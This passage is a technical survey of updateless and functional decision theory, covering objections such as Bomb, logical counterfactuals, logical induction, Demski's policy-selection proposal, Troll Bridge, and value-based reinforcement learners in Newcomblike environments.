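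MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign minus sign marks positive numbers, and different functions if it marks negative ones. The calculators' physical properties don't determine which description is correct. He adds that one could turn a simple physical cause into a full predictor by small steps, and that at some point a tiny change would have to switch the theory's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

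A graded notion of dependence might avoid that sudden switch. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who copies the agent's move 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The opponent's move depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance, so the agent's choice should change the probability of each move without determining which one the opponent makes. They can describe the right model here because the problem description mentions the agent's algorithm, but they have no general method for modeling an opponent who relies on imperfect knowledge of the agent.

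### Supposing that a function returns something else

To compare policies, the agent has to work out what would happen if its decision function returned "break the promises" and what would happen if it returned "keep them". What the function returns is a mathematical fact, so at least one of these suppositions is contradictory, like supposing that 34 + 42 is 77. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction.

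Soares and Fallenstein describe one way to work with such suppositions using formal proofs. Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries the policies in turn, looking for a proof that the outcome results if the agent's algorithm returns that policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In the case of the blackmailer who has read the agent's code, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing 100 and losing 150. The procedure starts with losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but it finds one for refusing, since the copy that the blackmailer examines would refuse as well. So it returns "refuse". No real computer could check whether every such proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein intend the procedure only as a definition of the best policy.

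It fails even as a definition. Suppose one uses it to find the best output for a trivial algorithm that always returns "low", where "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can prove that this algorithm doesn't return "medium", and therefore also that if it returns "medium", it earns 3, because a false condition implies anything. The procedure may then name "medium" as the best policy.

This problem doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates itself. If it could prove that it doesn't return some policy, it could also prove that returning that policy leads to the best outcome, and so it would return it. No such proof exists, then, as long as arithmetic is consistent. But this argument covers only outcomes that follow with certainty. An agent that uses probabilities would have to calculate the probability of an outcome given that its algorithm returns something it doesn't return. That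 event is impossible, so the conditional probability is undefined.

Schwarz raises further difficulties. An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. These axioms imply that the supposition is false, so the agent's degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed, such as whether a theory that gave a different answer to this problem would also give different answers to others. If it would, an agent might choose an act here because of the good that a different act does elsewhere. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem. That is an ordinary possibility, so supposing it would avoid the contradictions. But the theory would again need to say which earlier events vary with the kind of agent one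 is, which Barnett tried to do with a policy node.

This trouble does not appear in the finite version, because o(w, π) is already given for every policy. The theory therefore works better as a way for a theorist to analyse a given problem than as a method an agent could apply without help.

### Bomb

In his best-known objection, MacAskill grants that the dependence is clear. In his case, called Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in either box. She makes one error in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are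 the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. If a horrible death is as bad as losing B dollars, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of B/10²⁴ dollars, and taking Right has a loss of 100 dollars. Left is the better policy as long as B is less than 10²⁶. MacAskill thinks that no sensible theory can recommend taking Left, because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of each act's result should choose the act with the best result.

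Defenders usually reply that of the people who would take Left, only one in a trillion trillion sees a bomb there and burns, while the rest save $100. They add that the predictor's error rate given in the story makes sense only as a probability from before the agent looked in the box, which gives a reason to evaluate the choice from that earlier standpoint. Both points are correct, but MacAskill is asking what the agent who does see the bomb should do.

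Defenders disagree about what that person should do. One participant in these discussions would adopt the theory in advance, but says that if he ever saw the bomb he would take Right, since the predictor's model of him must already have done so. This avoids the fire, but an agent that reasons this way takes Right, and the predictor will predict this. Schmied accepts that a person should take Left and explains the person's choice as cooperation with her past self.

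Another reply, in a comment on MacAskill's critique, traces the intuition to selfishness. The commenter argues that updateless decision theory forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies, because its utility function ranges over whole worlds and doesn't single out the one who is deciding. Humans plausibly care more about themselves than about a simulation or a counterpart who saves $100, so the theory may be a bad guide for them. The commenter thinks this matters less for artificial agents, since their designers needn't give them selfish values. If this is right, people's intuitions about Bomb are evidence about what they value as much as about how they should decide.

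Schwarz gives a less dramatic case in which someone can avoid ruin by making a single one-dollar payment to a blackmailer. He thinks refusing would be insane, though he admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. He also suggests that a designer could get the benefits by building a causal decision theorist with different values, such as enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to giving in. In the promise example, an agent that values keeping its word at more than 10 per promise will keep all three promises on causal grounds, and benefactors will reward it. This approach doesn't need logical dependence, but it covers only the dispositions that someone thought of building in, whereas an updateless agent can work out for itself which dispositions are beneficial.

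Critics also describe situations in which followers of the theory do badly because someone dislikes the theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, for example, imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. Defenders call such problems unfair, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that each one has a counterpart that punishes a rival theory. Arbital calls a problem fair for an updateless theory if the payoff depends only on what the agent would do given each possible observation. For a theory that updates, the payoff must depend only on what the agent does given the observations it actually makes. Counterfactual mugging meets only the first standard, so appealing to fairness can't decide which kind of theory is better.

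### Do acts and policies raise different questions?

Both sides of the dispute could be right about different things. MacAskill notes that moral philosophers evaluate acts, characters, motives and rules, and that a theory has to say which it is about. They also distinguish the standard that makes something right from the method to use in practice. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. Causal decision theory could likewise be the correct standard for acts even if agents do better by following another method.

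Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, reports similar views from two colleagues. Daniel Herrmann holds that updateless decision theory applies the evidential standard to policies, so its answer differs because the question is different. Cole Wyeth would divide the subject into separate theories of actions, policies and agents. In the essay *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against dividing the subject so that the theories don't conflict.

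Demski's argument depends on his definition of a decision problem. He defines it as a function that takes a whole decision procedure as input and returns what happens and how much utility results. The function can call the procedure at several decision-points, but it has no access to the procedure's code. A decision-point specifies what the agent believes and which acts are open to it, which is how many theorists describe an entire decision problem.

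Transparent Newcomb, the variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes, shows what choosing one policy for all observations adds. In Demski's version, the agent sees that the large box is empty. The only choice left is whether to take the $1,000 in the small box, and causal and evidential decision theorists take it. But the predictor had already consulted the agent's decision procedure to decide whether to fill the large box. Agents that would leave the small box even if they saw that the large one was empty find a million dollars in the large box.

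The best policy depends on which observation the predictor asks about, as one of Demski's readers points out. With an infallible predictor, who fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one, the payoffs are:

| Policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave the small box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Leave it only if the large box is full | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
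| Leave it only if the large box is empty | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Always take both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, an agent that sees an empty one can take the $1,000 without losing anything. If the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it contains a million. A decision-point alone doesn't contain the information needed to tell these problems apart.

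Demski's main objection is that some decision-points describe situations the agent could not be in. In the case of the gene that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, smokers are supposed to have the gene more often than non-smokers. But causal decision theorists all smoke, whether or not they have the gene, so the statistic cannot hold among them. A causal decision theorist who believes it applies to her has false beliefs about her own situation. Her decision-point is coherent, and the mismatch appears only when one works out what happens to agents who use her procedure in the problem. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens to agents that use that procedure. He thinks it is unfair to blame a procedure for its performance in problems that are not calibrated for it.

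Demski considers two versions of this condition. The first, roughly, requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate given what it observes, but allows the predictor to ask what the agent would do on seeing something that it never sees. The second requires accurate beliefs even in the cases that the predictor only imagines. Under this version, an agent that sees a full large box can't be certain that the box is full, because the agent may itself be part of the predictor's imagination. Such an agent can often reach the profitable decision by updating in the ordinary way. Demski leans towards the first version because it seems to cover more problems, though he thinks the two may be equally general.

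An updateless agent does best under the first version when the test is average performance. It pays in counterfactual mugging and leaves the small box in transparent Newcomb. Demski concludes that the theories are rival answers to one question. But someone who separates acts from policies can accept his definition and still reject the test. She can say that average performance is the right way to judge a procedure, but that an agent who has already seen the empty box is asking a different question. David Lewis, a founder of causal decision theory, also rejected anything like calibration, because he wanted a theory that can advise people who are mistaken about themselves.

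Demski also gives an argument that doesn't start from average performance. An agent in nature is a collection of parts and decisions that serve common purposes, as a shark's skin and fins both help it swim. Advice that sets some of the agent's decisions against others is therefore bad for it. A causal decision theorist who would pay to stop herself from refusing Omega tomorrow is in conflict with herself. Demski allows, however, that an agent may care only about the world it turns out to be in. Such an agent can refuse to pay on tails without being in conflict with its earlier self, because learning which world is real was part of learning what it cares about. The argument therefore applies only to agents whose decisions already share a purpose, which includes the agent in the promise example because it simply adds up its gifts and costs.

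### Whose prior?

An updateless agent doesn't need to know when a reading will happen, but it does need a prior that covers every situation it might face and knowledge of which worlds depend on its policy. These requirements can be hard to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise plays Omega's game. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33.

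No-mega still matters to an updateless agent after Omega has appeared, because what the agent does in front of Omega also affects what it gets in the worlds where No-mega comes instead. Yudkowsky replied that he would pay Omega only because he has no particular reason to expect a No-mega. The outcome also depends on what No-mega predicts. If No-mega bases the reward on what he would do *knowing* about No-mega, he can take that into account and still collect the reward.

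It is even harder to know who responds to whom when the other party is reasoning about the agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to no more than 10. The human knows that the agent can predict him, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The agent gets less despite being the better predictor, because it treats the human's number as given while the human relies on its response.

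The prior also determines whether the agent should pay. If the prior probability of heads is h, paying Omega is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive when h is above 1/101. If the prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, h is zero, so the agent refuses, which is the correct choice under updateless decision theory. For the same reason, the value in the promise example returns to −5 if the prior already includes the results of the early readings.

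The advice to ignore one's observations is incomplete unless it specifies which facts count as observations and which belong to the prior. An agent that adopts the theory today could use its current beliefs as the prior. It would then pay in future muggings but refuse in any whose outcome it already knows. Likewise, a designer who already knows how a coin landed has no reason to build an agent that pays on the losing side. An agent could instead start from almost complete ignorance, as with Meacham's ur-priors. It would then have to weigh every mugger and benefactor it could not rule out from that state, including those that all its current evidence counts against. It would also have to decide whether to treat even mathematical facts, such as a distant digit of π, as unknown.

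Demski concedes that needing a prior is a real drawback of updateless decision theory. For any problem that meets his first calibration condition, some updateless procedure does best. But no single procedure does best in all of them, because the problem doesn't specify which prior to use, so the prior has to be part of the procedure. Causal and evidential decision theorists do well in fewer problems, but the decision-point itself contains what they need, though the causal theorist also needs information about causes. Demski thinks the drawback is small for an agent that already has a prior, as many theoretical models do, and large for one whose concepts change over time. He suggests that such an agent might keep its prior alongside its current beliefs, so that it could revise the prior when it thinks of something new.

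## Policy selection by a reasoner that is still working things out

Updateless decision theory needs a prior, but no real reasoner has one that fully obeys the laws of probability. Those laws require an agent to be certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what it already believes, including every digit of π and the output of every program. A real agent could have a complete copy of the program that a benefactor uses to decide on gifts and still not know whether it will receive a gift until it runs the program.

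Running the program changes the agent's probabilities much as a letter from the benefactor would. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski describes thinking longer as a kind of updating, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to avoid updating. An agent that has to choose its policy before it learns anything by thinking has to choose before it has thought about which policy is best.

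*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why withholding mathematics from a universal inductor doesn't create the right kind of ignorance. A universal inductor is an idealised reasoner that predicts a sequence by favouring continuations with short descriptions. The digits of π have a very short description, and a sequence that matches them for a long time and then departs from them has a longer one. After enough digits, the reasoner predicts the rest correctly even if it doesn't know that it is dealing with arithmetic. An agent can be uncertain about a digit of π only if its computation is limited.

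### Logical induction

The best-developed theory of such limited reasoners is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues presented in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50 percent on day n, anyone may buy the share from the reasoner or sell it back for 50 cents that day.

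The market counts as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out fairly quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that shares in claims of the form "this digit of π is even" kept selling for 30 cents before anyone had calculated the digits. If half of these claims turn out to be true, a trader who buys every share makes an average of 20 cents on each, without calculating anything. The price therefore has to move towards 50 cents. A logical inductor can thus learn a pattern long before it can check the individual cases.

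Logical induction sets a weaker standard than the usual one. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that a bookie can offer an agent who violates them a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose money. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that this argument limits the bookie to what the agent knows but lets the bookie work out every logical consequence of that knowledge. Logical induction requires only that the agent isn't *easy* to exploit in this way.

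A logical inductor's guarantees concern the long run. Early on, it has had little time to correct its prices, so its probabilities can be almost anything.

### Choosing early and acting late

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a compromise between choosing a policy without any thought and choosing it after thinking everything through. An agent that has to act at a late stage n does the following:

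1. It runs a logical inductor to an earlier stage f(n), which is much smaller than n. Demski gives log n as an example.
2. It considers a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes the agent's beliefs at stage n as input and returns an act.
3. Using only its beliefs from stage f(n), it estimates how much utility it can expect if it follows each policy, and picks the policy with the highest estimate.
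4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen policy, and performs the act that the policy returns.

In symbols, with P for the set of policies, Bₙ for the beliefs at stage n and E with a subscript for an expectation at that stage:

best = the p in P with the highest E_f(n)[U | policy = p]

act = best(Bₙ)

The agent can still use its later thinking, because one of the available policies is "do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the later beliefs". This is usually the policy to pick when nobody responds to the agent's policy. Demski expects most useful policies to be about this simple and to leave most of the thinking to the later inductor.

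The set of policies has to grow slowly as n increases. If the agent compares too many policies at once, it has probably overestimated the one with the highest estimate. With a smaller set, traders can notice the overestimates and bet against them. *Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of the proposal, suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies that depend on only a few key beliefs.

The agent also explores by picking a policy at random on rare occasions, in a way that its early beliefs can't predict. Suppose it can take either 5 or 10 but wrongly believes that taking 10 would leave it with −10. Without exploration, it would never take the 10 and so never find out that it was wrong.

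In the previous theory, an agent had to suppose that its decision function returned something it doesn't return, which is a contradiction. Here the agent hasn't yet worked out which policy it will pick, so it can use ordinary conditional probabilities. Demski illustrates this with XOR blackmail, in which a reliable predictor sends a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster is coming or the agent would pay on getting the letter, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no disaster, so an evidential decision theorist pays. At stage f(n), the disaster is equally likely under either policy, so the agent adopts the policy of not paying.

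### A predictor with less computing power than the agent

The method does well in a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor. The predictor runs a logical inductor only to stage g(n), which is earlier than n, and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the agent then seems at least 95 percent likely to take one box. By stage n, the agent can simulate the predictor and knows what is in the box. An agent that acts on this knowledge takes both boxes, whether or not the million is there. The predictor can't follow all of this reasoning, but it can learn that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

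If the agent selects its policy at a stage f(n) well before g(n), the predictor has time to repeat that calculation and see which policy the agent selects. At f(n), the agent doesn't yet know what is in the box, but it can tell that the policy of taking one box goes with $1,000,000 and the policy of taking both goes with $1,000. It therefore selects one-boxing. At stage n, it still takes only the one box, even though it now knows that the box is full and that it could take the extra $1,000.

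The agent can even use the early calculation to exploit the predictor's cutoff. A policy of taking one box with a probability just above 95 percent keeps the box full and collects the extra $1,000 almost one time in twenty, for an average of nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to its confidence that the agent will take one box, each percentage point of two-boxing costs the agent $10,000 and gains it $10, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

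The compliance problem doesn't arise inside this procedure, because the agent uses its later beliefs only as an input to the policy, not to decide whether to follow it. Demski thinks such an agent might have little reason to switch to another policy that runs equally fast, since it could look up what that policy would do and do the same. But he finds this unsatisfying, because the policy is fixed from stage f(n) onwards. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming into conflict with its earlier choice.

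### What each choice of f costs

Suppose Omega, from counterfactual mugging, uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. Before the agent can calculate the digit, it gives each result a probability of one half, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950 and the agent adopts it. If f(n) is late enough for the agent to have calculated the digit, and the digit is on the losing side, paying is worth −$100 and the agent refuses.

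One can always choose a slower-growing f so that the agent also pays when the digit is easier to calculate, but the agent then takes seriously more possibilities that a little thought would rule out. If f grows slowly enough, the agent would pay a stranger who asks for $100 and says he would have given it $10,000 if 34 + 42 had been 77.

In the promise example, suppose that each reading is a calculation that the agent could repeat if it had enough time. The value of keeping the promises then depends on how far the agent has got by stage f(n):

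| What the agent has worked out by stage f(n) | Expected extra gifts from keeping the promises | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whether gifts depend on its policy | 0 | 0 − 30 = −30 |
| That readers reward promise-keepers, but no results of readings | 0.5 | 50 − 30 = +20 |
| The results of the early readings as well | 0.25 | 25 − 30 = −5 |
| The results of all the readings | 0 | 0 − 30 = −30 |

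The first row is only one possibility, because beliefs that early could just as well put the number of extra gifts at five.

A slow f also delays the point at which the agent starts to act sensibly. Suppose an inductor needs 100 stages before its beliefs are any good. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses sensible policies from stage 10,000 onwards. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it does so only from about stage 10³⁰. But the logarithm makes the agent easier to predict. At stage 10³⁰, a predictor limited to the cube root of n has reached stage 10¹⁰. It can follow an agent that uses the logarithm, which selects its policy at about stage 100, but not one that uses the square root, which selects its policy at stage 10¹⁵.

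The agent therefore doesn't need to know when the readings happen, but it needs some idea of how much computing its readers have done. This is less information than a schedule, though an agent that can't identify its benefactors may not have it either. The agent could choose a very small f to be safe, much as Fisher's defender could place the critical point at the beginning of time, but its policy would then be based on nearly arbitrary beliefs.

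Sometimes no choice of f is early enough. Demski describes an agent whose creator examines its code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers leaves the agent somewhat worse off, but never existing would be worse. If the agent selects its policy before it has worked out that it exists, it will choose to plant them. But if its designers give it facts about itself at the start, or feed it data from its sensors, it may infer its own existence before it can select any policy.

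### Troll Bridge

Demski thinks that policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge for every f that keeps growing. An agent can stay on its side of a bridge and get 5, or cross and get 10. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, in which case the agent gets 0. The agent would do best by crossing on purpose, but it can argue as follows:

- Suppose that, by stage f(n), there is a proof that crossing gives 0.
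- Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does so either because its best policy is to cross or because it is exploring.
- Given the proof, its best policy is to stay, since 5 is more than 0. So it must be exploring.
- The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.

This proves that *if* there is a proof that crossing gives 0, then crossing gives 0. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So there is a proof that crossing gives 0, and once the agent finds it, the agent crosses only when it explores. Each of those crossings ends with an explosion, so experience seems to confirm that crossing gives 0.

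A slower f only delays when the agent finds the proof. The agent could get 10 every time by crossing on purpose, and only its own reasoning stops it. This holds even if one considers the problem unfair because the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing and not just to the crossing.

Demski presented this as a sketch that he hadn't checked in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested considering a trader that starts with 90 percent of the market's money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that this trader would probably lose everything as soon as the inductor proved that crossing is bad, but he agreed that the point needed checking.

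### Rewards for the agent and rewards for its other possible selves

Demski also distinguishes two types of updateless reasoning by who benefits. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that leaves the $1,000 behind is the one that gets the million. He calls this "all-upside" updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing, and the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in. He calls this "mixed-upside" and notes that whether there is an overall gain depends entirely on the prior.

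The promise example contains both. In the version with two equally likely worlds, keeping the promises benefits the agent itself only in the world with a benefactor. An agent that cares only about all-upside benefits would therefore choose to keep its promises only in that world, a selective policy that some benefactors don't reward.

Asymptotic decision theory secures only the all-upside benefits. It treats a decision as one in a long series and picks the strategy with the highest expected reward in the present round. It estimates that reward with a rule that maps each strategy to the outcome for an agent using it. Against a weak predictor, this rule can map one-boxing to a full box. But as *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* explains, the method always relies on the inductor's best current estimate. When Omega asks for money because of a digit of π, the agent regards the digit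 as settled and sees no benefit in paying.

The same post proposes average decision theory, which picks the policy with the highest average reward over the rounds so far. If the earlier digits split evenly, paying averages $4,950, so this agent pays. But the result depends on which earlier problems belong to the series. If the series includes only the rounds in which Omega asked for money, the average is −$100. Policy selection doesn't require placing the problem in a series, which Demski counts in its favour. He also thinks that asymptotic decision theory goes badly wrong when several agents interact.

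Policy selection can secure both types of benefit if f(n) is early enough. Demski doubts that any natural method would secure the mixed-upside benefits without the others. However, he finds it plausible that an agent should use a separate mechanism for each, with firm guarantees for the rewards that reach the agent itself and a looser compromise for the rest. This seems sensible when the benefactors are unknown, because the agent would then depend less on an arbitrary prior for the gifts it can actually receive.

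### Can anything guide the choice of f?

Demski called his proposal "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on f. A commenter, Stuart Armstrong, suggested looking for muggings at the beginning and deciding what to do as soon as one turns up. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging.

Years later, Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the beliefs at stage f(n). Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but the first choice then rests on even worse beliefs. He argued that no general solution exists, because an agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought for so long that it has taken them in, or if it was lucky with its prior. Demski would rather follow human intuitions about what to ignore.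 He warned that an agent that ignores too much can hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little can miss chances to cooperate.

In his 2019 follow-up, he asks only that the agent's early beliefs reflect how poor they are, which would let it select the policy of waiting until it had thought more. Logical induction doesn't guarantee even this. He also describes two such agents playing Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each agent wants to settle its policy first so that the other has to respond to it. This gives both a reason to select a policy at an earlier stage, so they end up competing to make the less informed decision.

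Soto develops this worry in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Yudkowsky objected there that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, since it can learn a fact and react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent still has to decide how much its acts should depend on what it learns. More dependence helps it respond to some situations but sometimes lets others exploit it, and agents with different priors will balance these effects differently.

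Another commenter on Soto's post proposed that an agent should update on the results of calculations but not on observations. In the promise example, such an agent still gets +20 if it learns about its early gifts from a letter, but −5 if it works out the same facts by calculation. The commenter accepted such losses in exchange for an agent that never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply distinguished, and pointed out that other agents might not respect the distinction.

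In 2025, Demski and colleagues looked for a test, applied to each fact separately, of whether an agent should update on it. They describe a mugging in which Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and may give $100 if it lands tails. The agent doesn't know the coin's bias, but first watches some practice tosses. If Omega bases the gift on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay only if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead bases the gift on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. The agent should therefore update on the practice tosses exactly when Omega does.

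In general, an agent can safely update on an observation if what it does after that observation has almost no effect on how likely each observation is or on how well it does after the others. If a reasoner's early beliefs followed this rule, bad beliefs would do less harm, because the agent would ignore later information only where it had a reason to. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get this result for an agent that is uncertain about calculations. It isn't clear what counts as an observation for such an agent, so they use its entire state of belief. But a statement that lists all of an inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to. They report an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that extends the inductor's probabilities to such statements, and they conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough to get the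 result.

Their paper also proves, under strong assumptions, that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent can estimate how good its future choices will be before it knows what they are. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this assumption with a condition on a logical inductor, under which the agent's errors shrink to zero on average as it learns. That would make the result more realistic, but it wouldn't tell the agent when to select its policy.

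Demski has also suggested abandoning a fixed starting point. An agent could begin by updating as usual and learn to be updateless by finding out from experience which of its policies other agents respond to.

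## Learning which policy pays: environments that react to the policy

If an agent could learn from experience which of its policies others respond to, it would not need a prior over possible readers or a forecast of when they will read its policy. It could try different ways of acting and keep the one that brought the most reward. Whether this works depends on whether the agent credits a reward to the act it has just performed or to its whole policy. An agent that already has a model of its environment faces a similar choice when it plans.

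### Acts and policies as evidence

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends both theories to an agent that acts many times and observes something after each act. The environment has a hidden state, which may contain information about the agent, such as a prediction. The agent's model μ assigns probabilities to the hidden state, each observation and the agent's own acts. The agent adds up the utility of its observations until a fixed final step.

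To value an act, the agent averages over the observations that might follow. For each one it counts the utility of the observation plus the value of carrying on from there. Three theories differ only in the probability they use for the next observation e, given the history h so far:

- Sequential causal decision theory uses μ(e | h, do(a)), so the next act a is no evidence about the hidden state.
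- Sequential action-evidential decision theory uses μ(e | h, a), so the next act is evidence.
- Sequential policy-evidential decision theory uses μ(e | h, π), where π is everything the agent would do from now until the final step. Acts that it may never get to perform are then evidence too.

Each theory allows only plans that the agent will still prefer at every later step. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy version of the causal theory would give the same results as the ordinary version, because intervening on later acts gives no evidence about the hidden state. Their proof does not apply to Barnett's theory, because the prediction in its graph depends on a separate node for the policy.

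In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses in Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent starts out thinking that the box is equally likely to be full or empty. The theories value the main plans as follows, in dollars:

| Plan | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
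| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The action-evidential agent evaluates the act of looking on its own. Looking is no evidence of what the box contains, so the agent expects to find it full half of the time. The policy-evidential agent evaluates the plan of looking and then taking one box whatever it sees, which makes a full box 99 percent likely. But it can't carry out this plan, because once it has seen the contents, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, and it knows in advance that it will then take both. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look and take one box. An updateless agent could look and still take one box.

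So an agent can treat its whole policy as evidence and still face the compliance problem, like the evidential agent that saw a complete list of its gifts. All three theories also require the model μ to describe how the hidden state is related to the agent's own acts, which an agent with unknown benefactors would have to learn.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Most of the theory assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the environment and the act the agent performs there. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. In a Newcomblike decision process, as the paper defines it, the reward and the next state can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which gives the probability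 of each act in each state. The reward for an act can then fall merely because the agent has become more likely to perform it.

Bell and colleagues illustrate this with automated cars. Suppose that a car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, and that other drivers don't know which. Careful driving presumably reduces accidents enough to make up for the slower journeys, so the experiment favours it. But once many such cars are on the road and known to rarely take risks, other drivers may cut them off and refuse to give way. Journeys then take longer and some of the safety gain disappears. The experiment measured the value of careful driving for a car that nobody expects to be careful. Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers bullying timid automated cars, though they think that most of a car's environment responds only to what the car does.

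In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor knows p but not which act the agent will choose, and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p.

| Probability of taking one box (p) | One box pays (10p) | Both boxes pay (10p + 5) | Average for the policy (5p + 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
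| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, the reward for taking both boxes is 5 higher than for taking one. But the average reward rises with p, so the best policy is to always take one box.

### Why a learner abandons the best policy

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, a group that includes many standard algorithms. Such a learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward it can expect after each act in each state. When an act a brings a reward r, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards r. In a problem with one state, with a learning rate α between 0 and 1, the rule is

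Q(a) ← (1 − α) × Q(a) + α × r

The learner usually performs the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another.

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. The term comes from philosophers who hold that a rational decision must still look best after the agent has made it. In the Newcomb table, only the policy of always taking both boxes is strongly ratifiable.

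The main theorem makes two assumptions about the learner. First, it is greedy in the limit: it becomes ever less likely to perform an act whose estimate is clearly below the highest. Second, its estimates are accurate in the limit: if it converges to a policy, the estimates approach the true expected rewards under that policy. If a learner that meets both conditions converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in the states the learner keeps visiting.

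To see why, suppose that the learner converges to a policy that selects act a with some positive probability, although act b has a higher expected reward under that policy. The learner's estimates become accurate, so its estimate for b eventually stays above its estimate for a by a fixed margin. Since the learner is greedy in the limit, the probability of a then goes to zero, which contradicts the supposition. Bell and colleagues show that the common algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the accuracy condition if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy and the algorithms store their estimates in a table, never stop exploring and use suitable learning rates.

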